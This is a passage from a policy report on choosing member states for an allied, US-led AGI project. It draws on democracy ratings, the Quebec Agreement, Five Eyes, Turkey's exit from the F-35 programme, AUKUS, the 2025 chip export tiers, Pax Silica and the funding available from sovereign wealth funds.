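| South Africa | Electoral democracy | 0.63 | Free |
| Israel | Electoral democracy | 0.59 | Free |
| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.57 | Free |
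| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.26 | Partly Free |
| Qatar | Closed autocracy | 0.09 | Not Free |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 0.08 | Not Free |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 0.05 | Not Free |

V-Dem scores the United States lower than South Korea, Taiwan and Israel, although the gap with Israel is well within the margin of error. The US score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year, and 2025 was the first year in more than half a century that V-Dem did not class the country as a liberal democracy. Elections hardly changed, and the largest decline was in the legislature's ability to constrain the president, the check that would matter most if a president wanted to misuse an AGI project.

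Freedom House reports a smaller decline. It lowered the United States' score by three points to 81 out of 100, level with South Africa and below South Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index*. India scores 62. Taiwan scores 93, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan maintains status as a 'free' country* (2026).

The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of index. V-Dem rates the United States, Britain and Canada as electoral democracies, so a rule that admitted only liberal democracies would exclude all three. That would be absurd for a project the United States is supposed to lead. If electoral democracies could join too, all nine of MacAskill's founders would qualify, as would Taiwan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa. Among the candidates in the table, only India and the three Gulf states would be excluded. Accepting every country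 Freedom House rates Free would give the same result.

Ratings also change after a state has joined. Freedom House gave Hungary 93 points for 2005, the year after it entered the EU, but by 2025 its score had fallen to 65. Of the 87 countries that were Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free for the next twenty years. If nine members each had the same odds, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would lose its Free status within twenty years would be about 70 percent. Rich, long-established democracies probably do better, but a project that checked its members only on admission would still be taking a considerable risk. Partly Free ratings are even less stable. Fewer than half of the countries rated Partly Free in 2005 have kept that rating, and more became Not Free than Free.

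### South Korea's martial law

South Korea has the highest score in the table, which V-Dem published just over a year after President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to suspend democracy. On the night of 3 December 2024, he declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building, some by climbing the fence, and 190 of them voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

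South Korea elected a president who was willing to use soldiers against the legislature, so a good rating did not rule out the danger. But its institutions stopped him within hours and removed him within months, which many countries have failed to do when their leaders tried something similar. On balance this seems to count in South Korea's favour, because we have better reason to trust a country's checks once they have survived a real attack.

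But AI might weaken the checks that worked. The Constitutional Court credited citizens who resisted, and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Amodei expects autonomous weapons and AI surveillance to remove this human reluctance, so a president with those tools might not have needed the soldiers' cooperation.

Yoon's power over the project as the leader of a member state would have depended on South Korea's rights. If the country had a vote and a dividend, he could have done little in six hours. If it were a founder in MacAskill's plan, it would have held part of the key, which Yoon could not have used alone. It would also have had access to the kill switches in the project's data centres, and the plan does not specify whether one government could trigger them by itself. Under Belfield's option of sending the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country,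 South Korea would have had a complete model on its territory, and Yoon could have sent troops to seize it.

An annual democracy rating is far too slow to deal with a government that uses force against its legislature or courts. The project would need a rule that automatically suspended such a member's access to weights, compute and kill switches, with the other members voting on when to restore it. The rule would also have to cover the United States, which would host half of the computers. It is hard to see how the other members could enforce it there unless their own kill switches worked.

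## What Five Eyes, the F-35 programme and AUKUS show about admitting members

The United States has already shut a partner out of a secret weapons project. Britain helped build the atomic bomb in reliance on promises from an American president. Within a year of the end of the war, Congress made it a crime to keep the most important of those promises, and Britain could do very little about it.

### Britain and the atomic bomb

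Britain was at first ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. In 1941 a committee of British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and their report helped persuade the Americans to build one. By early 1943 the American project was much larger than the British one, and its managers had stopped sharing most of their work with Britain. Churchill spent months lobbying Roosevelt to resume sharing, and in August they signed the Quebec Agreement.

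Aschenbrenner cites the 1943 Quebec Agreement between the United States and Britain as a precedent because of its promises about using the atomic bomb, but it also had terms on secrecy and control. Neither country could pass information to a third without the other's consent. The agreement set up a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to oversee the work. Scientists could exchange research with colleagues in the same field, but sharing the designs of the big plants needed separate approval. The president would decide what commercial advantages Britain could have after the war. The secrecy terms kept out the Soviet Union, then an ally, and France, even though several French physicists worked in the project's laboratory in Montreal.

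In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a second document that cooperation would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. Roosevelt never sent this document or the earlier Quebec Agreement to the Senate, and after he died American officials could not find their copy of the second one. Congress therefore wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 without knowing what he had promised. The Act banned giving other countries almost any information about making nuclear weapons, with no exception for Britain. It was probably stricter because, while Congress was considering the bill, the public learned that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, had passed secrets to Moscow. The law's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, reportedly told Churchill years later that if he had seen the Quebec Agreement, there would have been no such act.

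Belfield is formally wrong to write that Britain and Canada had no part in the Manhattan Project's decisions, because British representatives gave the consent that the agreement required before the United States bombed Japan. In practice he is close to right, since Britain could not have stopped the Americans. In 1948, after senators discovered the British right of consent and demanded its removal, Britain gave it up in return for limited technical information.

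Congress could not take back what British scientists had learned. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the team that tested a British bomb in 1952. Close nuclear cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb and needed American help less.

Without a treaty, Roosevelt's promise was worth little after he died. Senate approval would have forced Congress to learn the terms, which might have been enough to protect Britain in 1946. But even a ratified treaty protects allies less than they might assume, because in American law a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. A state joining an allied AI project should therefore want both ratification and something it would still hold if Washington broke the agreement. MacAskill's founding members would have data centres and parts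 of the key, but an ally that had contributed only money and researchers to Belfield's project would be in much the same position as Britain in 1946.

### Five Eyes

The same two governments made a much more durable agreement in March 1946, five months before the Atomic Energy Act. The UKUSA agreement covered signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and the work of decoding them. It made sharing the default, and either side needed the other's agreement to withhold a subject, whereas the Quebec Agreement had required special approval to share the most valuable information.

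UKUSA probably lasted partly because both sides kept contributing. Britain had listening stations in places the United States could not easily reach, and if either country had stopped sharing, it would soon have lost the other's intercepts. By contrast, the United States already had Britain's main contribution to the bomb by 1945. An AI project's chip suppliers would be more like Britain in UKUSA, because the project would need them to keep delivering.

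The Five Eyes members were the English-speaking countries that had broken codes together during the Second World War, and nobody chose them by comparing candidates. Canada made its own agreement with the United States in 1949, and Australia and New Zealand had become full partners by 1956. No country has joined since, although in 2021 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked for a study of adding South Korea, Japan, India and Germany.

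Even wartime allies had to meet a security standard. In 1948, the United States stopped sending Australia classified information after decoded Soviet messages revealed a leak in the Australian foreign ministry. The following year, Australia set up a domestic security service, ASIO, partly to regain American trust, and the United States gradually resumed sharing.

Countries outside Five Eyes can still get some of its intelligence. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 describe about thirty "third parties" that exchange signals intelligence with the United States on narrower terms. Some belong to regional groups, including a European one of fourteen countries and a Pacific one in which South Korea and India have taken part. Third parties get help on shared targets, such as terrorist groups, without general access to methods. The five members have an understanding not to target one another,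 but US National Security Agency documents describe most third parties as legitimate targets. An allied AI project could copy this arrangement by selling some models to friendly states outside it and sharing particular safety results with them.

New Zealand's dispute with Washington in the 1980s reduced its access to American intelligence but did not end its membership of Five Eyes. In 1985 it refused a visit by an American destroyer because the US Navy would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States cut off much of the military intelligence it had been sending and, in 1986, suspended its promise to defend New Zealand. New Zealand opened a listening station at Waihopai in 1989, but full intelligence sharing returned only around 2009.

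The United States could demote New Zealand quietly because Five Eyes has no votes to take away, and each agency can choose to share less intelligence with a partner. But under MacAskill's plan, a dispute like the one over nuclear ships could leave an estranged founder with its full say in major decisions for two decades, unless the treaty allowed the others to suspend it.

### The F-35 and Turkey

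Belfield considers the F-35 fighter a closer model for an allied AI project than CERN, the European physics laboratory, because the F-35 is an American-led military programme built by private companies. The programme has three tiers of partners, based on how much each paid towards development. The tiers affect technology transfer, the right to bid for work and the order in which countries get aircraft. Britain paid about $2 billion and was the only partner in the top tier. Italy and the Netherlands, in the second tier, paid roughly $1 billion and $800 million. Canada, Australia, Denmark, Norway and Turkey, in the third, each paid between about $110 million and $175 million.

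Paying into the F-35 programme did not give partners full access to its technology. Britain threatened to pull out in 2006 because it feared it would be unable to operate its own jets independently. It got assurances about that, but the United States still refused to give any partner the full source code for the aircraft's software. The equivalent in an AI project would be the algorithmic secrets.

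The F-35 programme has added no partners since 2002, and countries that came later have bought the aircraft as customers. In *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists Belgium, Israel, Japan, Poland and South Korea as customers, with Singapore planning to follow. For most of these countries, getting the jet mattered more than having a say in developing it. Many states that want advanced AI would also care more about getting it than about helping to shape its development.

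Turkey planned to buy as many as 100 F-35s, and its companies made 1,005 different parts for the jet. But Turkey also bought the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared the system's radar could collect data on how to detect the F-35, whose main advantage is stealth. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, called the S-400 a "Russian intelligence collection platform", according to Washington Examiner's *Lockheed* (2019). At a US Department of Defense briefing that June, she said Turkey could stay in the programme if it cancelled the purchase. Deliveries of the S-400 began in July, and within a week the United States had removed Turkey without having to show that it had leaked anything.

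Turkey did not get its F-35s. The ones already built stayed in the United States, and GAO reported that no material Turkey had paid for was being sent to Turkey. The US Air Force later bought eight of the jets as part of an $861.7 million contract for fourteen, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Pentagon estimated that Turkey also lost about $9 billion in expected work.

Turkey kept some equipment and a good deal of experience after its removal from the F-35 programme. Defense Archives' *Five years after their suspension from the F-35 program* found that, more than five years later, Turkish Aerospace Industries still had American-owned tools and test equipment for making the jet's centre fuselage. The US Navy had only recently asked shipping companies about bringing them back. The factory that Turkey had set up for this work also developed the fuselage of the country's own new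 fighter, the Kaan. The United States could not quickly recover large machines from an ally, so an AI project should not count on recovering chips from a hostile country.

Removing Turkey cost the F-35 programme much more than officials first suggested. In Marine Corps Times' *Turkey officially kicked out of F-35 program* (2019), Lord estimates that moving the work to American suppliers would take $500 million to $600 million. GAO's 2021 edition estimated that setting up new suppliers would cost only $108 million, although the programme had not yet negotiated prices with them. But according to GAO's 2022 edition, the programme had spent $1.355 billion by July 2021 and expected to spend another $46.6 million. The $108 million estimate probably covered only part of the work, since it is so far below that total.

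Replacement parts also cost more. Defense Archives quotes a later GAO finding that the change would add $800,000 to $1 million to each airframe and about $300,000 to each engine. At 150 jets a year, that comes to $165 million to $195 million. GAO reported in 2023 that a shortage of centre fuselages, caused partly by Turkey's removal, could delay all deliveries from 2023 to 2025 by about a month.

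These sums are small for a programme with acquisition costs above $428 billion. The programme could afford to remove Turkey because Turkey did only 6 or 7 percent of the industrial work, and an American company, Northrop Grumman, already made the same fuselage section. Even so, the programme planned to accept Turkish parts until 2022, three years after it had declared Turkey a security risk. An AI project could not remove the Netherlands in the same way, because the project would have no other source for ASML's machines. It should arrange a replacement before it gives a supplier rights that it might later want to withdraw.

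In July 2026 President Trump said he would lift the sanctions on Turkey and might sell it F-35s (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On 1 December he said Turkey had agreed to give up its Russian S-400s. However, Newdick (2026), in *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*, found no agreed recipient for the S-400s and no timetable, and the State Department said its position had not changed. A 2019 law forbids transferring F-35s to Turkey while it has the S-400s. An ally negotiating with the White House should plan for Congress either to hold the president to a security condition, as it has here, or to override a president's promise to share, as it did in 1946.

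### AUKUS Pillar II

AUKUS is a defence pact that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Its first part, Pillar I, will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers joint work on other advanced technology, including AI, quantum technology, cyber security, undersea drones and hypersonic missiles.

AUKUS has three members because it began as a submarine deal. The United States had shared its naval reactor technology only with Britain, and Australia asked both for help. Pillar II then started with the same three countries, which already trusted one another through Five Eyes. Canada and New Zealand did not join because they were not part of the submarine deal. France lost a submarine contract worth tens of billions of dollars and recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra.

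The three AUKUS countries have already shared AI models. In a trial in Britain in April 2023, they flew drones together to find and track military targets, retrained the AI models during flight, and exchanged them. This is a small precedent for sharing weights among allies, but a stolen model that recognises tanks is much less dangerous than stolen AGI.

American export law slowed AUKUS down. Companies needed licences to send most military technology even to Australia and Britain, and getting one could take months. Congress authorised an exemption in December 2023, on condition that the two countries' own export controls were comparable to America's. In April 2024 the State Department said they did not yet meet that condition. Australia had just passed a law making it a crime to give controlled technology to many foreign nationals without a permit, even inside Australia. The department approved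 both countries in August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September 2024, almost three years after AUKUS was announced.

The exemption applies only to approved companies and organisations, and excluded technologies still need licences. These include naval nuclear propulsion, much missile technology and some stealth and undersea equipment. The Australian government estimated that the exemption would remove the licence requirement for more than 70 percent of the American defence exports to Australia that had been subject to it. Much of the remainder is the most sensitive technology, which a government would most want from an ally.

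The three AUKUS governments began discussing other participants in 2024. In April, when PINA published *Aukus weighs expanding security pact to deter China in South Pacific* (2024), they said they were considering working with Japan on Pillar II projects. By September they were also consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea. They said they would consider what each country could contribute in technology, money and industry, and whether it could protect sensitive information. They offered cooperation on individual projects rather than membership. As far as is publicly known, none of the four countries had become a member by December 2026.

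Japan has waited longest to join Pillar II of AUKUS, partly because it had no broad system of security vetting for people who handle sensitive economic and technical information until a 2024 law took effect in 2025. New Zealand's ban on nuclear-powered ships is less of an obstacle, because Pillar II does not include the submarines.

AUKUS's existing members may also want results before they add anyone. Edel (2026) writes in *AUKUS Turns Five* that the partnership has built "the scaffolding for deterrence" and now has to prove that it works. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, credits Pillar II with useful mechanisms for cooperation but treats delivery as the test. New members would bring money and skills, but they would also need clearances, legal changes and a part in decisions, which the three governments have found hard enough to arrange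 among themselves.

### How long admission takes

All these groups started small, and the ones that shared the most hardly grew. NATO is the obvious counterexample, having gone from 12 members to 32. But joining NATO does not give a country access to American weapon designs or to everything that Five Eyes collects, so its growth says little about how many states could share model weights. The more relevant dates are these:

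| Step | Began | Finished | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring wartime atomic cooperation | January 1943 | August 1943 | 7 months |
| Restoring it after the 1946 Act | August 1946 | July 1958 | 12 years |
| Five Eyes reaching five full members | March 1946 | 1956 | About 10 years |
| Replacing Turkey's F-35 parts | July 2019 | About March 2022 | Over 2½ years |
| AUKUS export exemption | September 2021 | September 2024 | 3 years |
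| Widening AUKUS Pillar II | April 2024 | Unfinished in December 2026 | Over 2½ years so far |

An allied AI project may not have that much time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. AGI is a more demanding standard, so it could come later. But a state that began in January 2027 and took as long as the AUKUS exemption would not finish until the end of 2029. These forecasts could easily be wrong by several years, and a government that doubts them has less reason to hurry.

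The first row of the table shows that governments can move much faster when leaders treat a project as urgent. British scientists were working in the United States within months of the Quebec Agreement, partly because the Americans accepted British vetting, which had missed the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs. Governments rushing to set up an AI project would also be tempted to trust each member's own checks.

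The project should therefore choose its founders assuming that the list will not change before AGI. It should give most weight to whether a state already has a working clearance system, export controls that Washington accepts and a record of protecting shared secrets. Britain, Canada and Australia largely have these. A state that still needs to pass new laws could start as a customer or supplier, as most countries that fly the F-35 have done.

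## The lines Washington has drawn for AI: the 2025 chip export tiers and Pax Silica

Since January 2025 the US government has twice decided which countries it wants on its side in AI. The first time, it sorted the world into three groups by how many AI chips each country could buy, then abandoned the scheme four months later. The second time, it invited countries into Pax Silica, a coalition on AI and chip supply chains that had 24 members by June 2026. Only nine foreign countries were both in the top group of the first list and in the coalition that June, so neither list is a ready-made set of candidates for an allied AI project.

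### Three tiers of chip buyers

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule was an export control, meaning a law that requires a licence to send listed technology abroad. It extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to every country and then exempted or limited countries by tier:

| Tier | Countries | AI chips they could import |
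|---|---|---|
| First | 18 allies and partners | No national limit |
| Second | Most of the world | About 50,000 per country through 2027, unless the buyer had special approval |
| Third | China, Russia and about twenty others, mostly under US arms embargoes | Almost none |

The first tier consisted of Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway and ten EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The second tier included India, Israel, Singapore, Poland, Switzerland and all the Gulf monarchies.

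The 50,000-chip limit referred to Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training AI. Elon Musk's company xAI had put 100,000 of them into a single site in Memphis in 2024, so a second-tier country could have imported half as many by the end of 2027. A government could double that limit by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards it, and a local company that met American security standards could apply to buy as many as 320,000.

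American cloud companies could also get approval to build abroad if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country. MacAskill's plan would likewise keep half of an allied project's computing power in the United States.

The rule was also the first American export control on model weights, covering unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies based in the first tier could receive them in first-tier countries without a licence, while sending them to most other places required one. The US government had therefore decided which countries' companies could hold such a model, though the rule did not oblige OpenAI or anyone else to send one to Germany. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 would fall below the 10^26 threshold.

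### Why allies objected

The rule left 17 of the EU's 27 members out of the first tier, dividing a single market in which goods are supposed to move freely. The European Commission complained on the day of the announcement. Poland protested too. It hosted thousands of American troops and spent a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO member, yet it had the same default limit as countries with no American alliance.

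Nvidia opposed the rule outright, and Microsoft asked the new administration to remove the limits on the second tier, arguing that those countries would turn to China. That argument was weak for chips in early 2025, because China was struggling to make enough for its own companies. The damage to goodwill was more serious, because a government that had just been placed below its neighbour had less reason to help enforce the tiers.

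On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The US government went back to negotiating with individual governments and later licensed large exports of chips to the Gulf.

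An allied project would have to rank countries, because under MacAskill's proposal founding members would have rights that later members lack. It could avoid some resentment by publishing its criteria. The Commerce Department never explained its placement of individual countries in the chip export tiers, so Portugal, in the second tier, had no way of knowing what it would have to change to join Spain in the first.

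### Who joined Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Seven countries signed the declaration, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025): the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, counts nine founding countries, including the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, probably because those two took part in the first discussions without signing, as Fortune (2025) reported. Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD had guest status.

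Seven more countries had joined by the spring of 2026: Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Sweden, Finland, Norway and the Philippines. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* lists ten more members that joined at a summit in June: the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Panama, Chile, Argentina, El Salvador, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan. That made 24, counting the EU as one. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF, gives 25 by August, and the reported number in November was 27.

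Each of these countries has something the supply chain needs. Durante, an expert at the National University of Singapore quoted in Fortune, thought Japan and South Korea were included for semiconductors, Australia for minerals, Israel for AI and defence technology, and Britain for its role in setting standards and its intelligence ties. Among the later members, Kazakhstan and Chile have minerals, Panama has the canal, and the Gulf states have energy and money.

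### What a signature commits a state to

Signing the Pax Silica Declaration commits a state to very little. The text consists of shared beliefs and intentions, such as reducing "excessive dependencies" and cooperating to enforce each country's own rules on sensitive technology. It provides for no votes, budget, inspections or procedure for expelling signatories. As the EU prepared to join, Paulic of the news agency Agence Europe quoted an assurance that the declaration is "not legally binding" and leaves the EU free to regulate as it likes. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

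One sentence in the declaration comes close to offering members a share in AI itself. The signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of technology shaping the AI economy, and the areas for partnership include "frontier foundation models". A government could cite this when asking to buy an American model, but could not use it to demand one, because the signatories promise only to try and the declaration does not define "trusted partners".

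A second document, the AI Opportunity Statement, requires even less of its signatories. It had 35 in June, including countries outside Pax Silica. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories commit to favouring growth over strict regulation of AI.

In practice, Pax Silica members get projects. In IANS's *AI security* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, lists a $50 million logistics platform for Panama, a manufacturing course designed with Stanford University and an industrial zone in the Philippines. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish that any of it had been appropriated or spent. The full $250 million would be one four-thousandth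 of what MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade.

The Philippine zone has already caused trouble for the government that agreed to it. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a planned site as large as 3,000 football fields that could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. More than 70 organisations have formed a network against it, and activists say it could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. An allied project that needed land and water from a member would face the same kind of opposition, whatever the terms of its treaty.

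### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a second, more demanding text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's release, gives the fullest account of the declaration's contents.

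The declaration describes two kinds of assets that the signatories will protect together. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components, manufacturing capabilities and knowledge whose theft could give a hostile state a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power networks, communications and digital platforms. The signatories also proposed five working groups:

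- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the AI supply chain
- "safe harbours" and security hubs for supply chains
- the security and resilience of AI

Model weights and algorithmic secrets fit the first category easily, since they are software and knowledge. But the declaration leaves their owners to guard them and gives no signatory a right to see another's. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) also presents preventing leaks as a central aim. The fifth working group is only a proposal so far, but if it produced common standards for vetting staff and securing data centres, it would do some of the preparation that an allied project needs.

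The new text is stricter than the 2025 declaration mainly in how it describes what to protect and in calling that protection a shared task. The 2025 declaration already contained the commitment to enforce national rules, in almost the same words. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding system of joint export restrictions on China.

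Even so, only ten of a reported 27 members signed it at first, partly because of how Washington arranged the event, which it called a "Founders Retreat". None of the ten members that had joined in June signed that day, and some may not have been asked to.

Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported three days earlier that EU countries objected to the vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate. Open Magazine expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week. Whether they did is unclear. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published on 25 November in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still referred to the United States and nine others.

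The order of signing is therefore poor evidence of which states would keep secrets best. Qatar and the Emirates signed before the Netherlands, although the Dutch have far more experience of protecting technology that China wants. A cautious government reads a text closely because it expects to have to comply with it. If an allied project favoured the states that accepted its terms fastest, it could admit investors like Qatar and the Emirates while the Netherlands, where ASML is based, was still negotiating.

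### Joining both camps

China has its own coalition, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which its government proposed in 2025 and President Xi Jinping launched in July 2026. AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) reports that a month later Reuters saw a draft State Department letter telling partners they could not belong to both that organisation and Pax Silica. The letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. It did not mention China by name, but said that signing Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations.

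Reuters could not learn when the letter would be sent or whether officials might still change it, and the State Department would not comment. Nobody has publicly confirmed since then that Washington sent it. Kazakhstan was the only country known in August to belong to both groups. It had joined Pax Silica in June as a possible source of critical minerals. The American official who spoke to Reuters said it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in both.

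Nothing in the 2025 declaration forbids joining China's organisation, so Washington would be adding a new condition if it objected to Kazakhstan doing so. It could still stop inviting Kazakhstan to meetings and investment projects. An allied project with a treaty would find it harder to exclude a member, so it should decide before anyone joins whether members may also belong to China's organisation. With Turkey and the F-35, the worry was that a Russian radar might collect data on the aircraft, but a seat in a Chinese-led organisation does not by itself transfer anything. An obligation to share research, data or computing facilities with China should disqualify a state, and a project could ban such obligations directly. A blanket ban on membership would also be hard to reconcile with MacAskill's plan, in which he hopes that China itself will buy shares.

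China's government objects to the whole approach. 观察者网 reported that after the San Francisco signing, China's foreign ministry said AI belongs to all humanity and countries should not form closed, exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily added that excluding China would raise costs and slow innovation. Exclusion would surely raise some costs, at least while China dominates the supply of several critical minerals. But these objections concern trade and do not give Washington a reason to let China access model weights.

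### Trust and contribution

The 2025 tiers mostly sorted countries by trust, and Pax Silica has mostly gathered them by contribution. For the countries that matter most here, the results were:

| Countries | Tier in January 2025 | In Pax Silica by June 2026 | Signed in San Francisco on 15 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Britain, Japan, South Korea | First | Yes, from the start | Yes |
| Germany, Netherlands | First | Yes | No, but expected to |
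| Canada, Taiwan | First | No, guests at the launch | No |
| France, New Zealand | First | No | No |
| Israel, Singapore | Second | Yes, from the start | Yes |
| India, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Second | Yes | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Second | Yes | No |
| Brazil, Saudi Arabia, South Africa | Second | No | No |

In June, 13 of Pax Silica's 24 members came from the second tier. Half of the first tier was missing, including two of the Five Eyes, France and five other EU members, although the EU's own signature partly makes up for the absence of those six. The two lists differ partly because they serve different purposes, and partly because the Trump administration wanted to sell more chips abroad and has been more willing than its predecessor to deal with the Gulf monarchies.

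Neither list is based on how well a country can protect model weights from theft, which is what an allied project would most need to know. The tiers reflected a judgement about whether chips might end up in China, which is easier to prevent than the theft of a file. Still, the first tier is the better starting point for deciding who might hold weights, because the rule let companies there receive them. It has too many countries for all of them to get full access. By the earlier leak calculation, 19 members, counting the United States, each with a 2 percent yearly risk, would have a 32 percent chance of at least one serious leak a year, compared with 17 percent for MacAskill's nine.

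Pax Silica is more useful as evidence of what countries will supply under contract. Kazakhstan offered minerals, the Philippines offered land, and the United Arab Emirates offered money and energy. None of them received a vote, a copy of the model weights or access to algorithmic secrets in return. They might ask for more if AGI looked close. But if a country already supplies what the project needs on these terms, that supply is a weak reason to make it a member.

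## Whether the project needs money from foreign states

Money is the main contribution that some candidates, such as Singapore and the Gulf states, could make to an allied AI project, but it is also the easiest to replace. Four American technology companies plan to spend about four times as much in 2026 as all the world's sovereign wealth funds put into new deals in 2025.

### What AI costs and what state funds have

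Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). That adds up to as much as $740 billion, most of it for AI. Bloomberg counts more than $3 trillion in longer-term commitments by these four companies and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026), but that total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. This spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover their investments.

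The table shows the largest sovereign wealth funds outside China. The sizes are rounded estimates for 2025, because GIC and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority do not publish theirs. The last column assumes a fund would put 2 percent of its assets into one risky project in a year.

| Fund | Size | 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Government Pension Fund Global, Norway | $2.1 trillion | $42 billion |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | $1.1 trillion | $22 billion |
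| Kuwait Investment Authority | $1 trillion | $20 billion |
| GIC, Singapore | $900 billion | $18 billion |
| Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia | $900 billion | $18 billion |
| Qatar Investment Authority | $500 billion | $10 billion |
| Temasek, Singapore | $300 billion | $6 billion |

On that assumption, the seven funds could supply $136 billion in a year, less than a fifth of what the four companies plan to spend. The 2 percent figure may be too high, because the consultancy Global SWF estimated that sovereign funds worldwide put roughly $180 billion into new deals across all industries in 2025.

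Norway's fund is the largest and one of the most restricted. Its rules bar it from investing in most unlisted companies, and in 2024 the Norwegian government decided against relaxing them. The fund could buy the project's bonds, or its shares if they traded publicly, but it could not give money directly to a new treaty organisation.

### A trillion-dollar example

MacAskill projects a cost of $1 trillion for the largest training run. In Forethought's version of his plan, founders invest in proportion to their equity. If the project had to raise the full $1 trillion, the United States would pay $520 billion, the eight other founders $150 billion between them, and later buyers $230 billion. That comes to only $900 billion, because the plan reserves the last tenth of the equity for countries in good standing without assigning anyone to pay for it. If the other shareholders covered the gap in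 proportion to their equity, they would pay about $578 billion, $167 billion and $256 billion, respectively.

The eight founders could afford their share. If they divided the $150 billion in proportion to the size of their economies, each would pay about 0.7 percent of one year's GDP. Germany would owe roughly $36 billion, Japan $31 billion, Britain $29 billion and New Zealand $2 billion. They could spread the payments over several years. The draft treaty also lets members contribute goods or services instead of cash, so the Netherlands could pay partly in chipmaking machines. In trade deals in 2025, Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion, although much of that was to be loans and guarantees.

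For the United States, $520 billion over four years would be $130 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of GDP, close to the Apollo programme's share at its peak. The federal deficit is already near $2 trillion a year, so borrowing the money would increase it by about 7 percent. The government could borrow that much, but getting Congress to vote for it would be harder.

The remaining $230 billion would come from later buyers, including any foreign states outside the founding group. Private investors could probably supply all of it. Anthropic raised nearly $120 billion through its first public share sale, in November 2026, and a private sale of $26 billion to seven technology companies (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). It expects to keep about $117 billion of that. It already had $131 billion on hand, according to the reading of its filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026).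 Anthropic alone therefore had about $250 billion, more than the project would need from all its later buyers.

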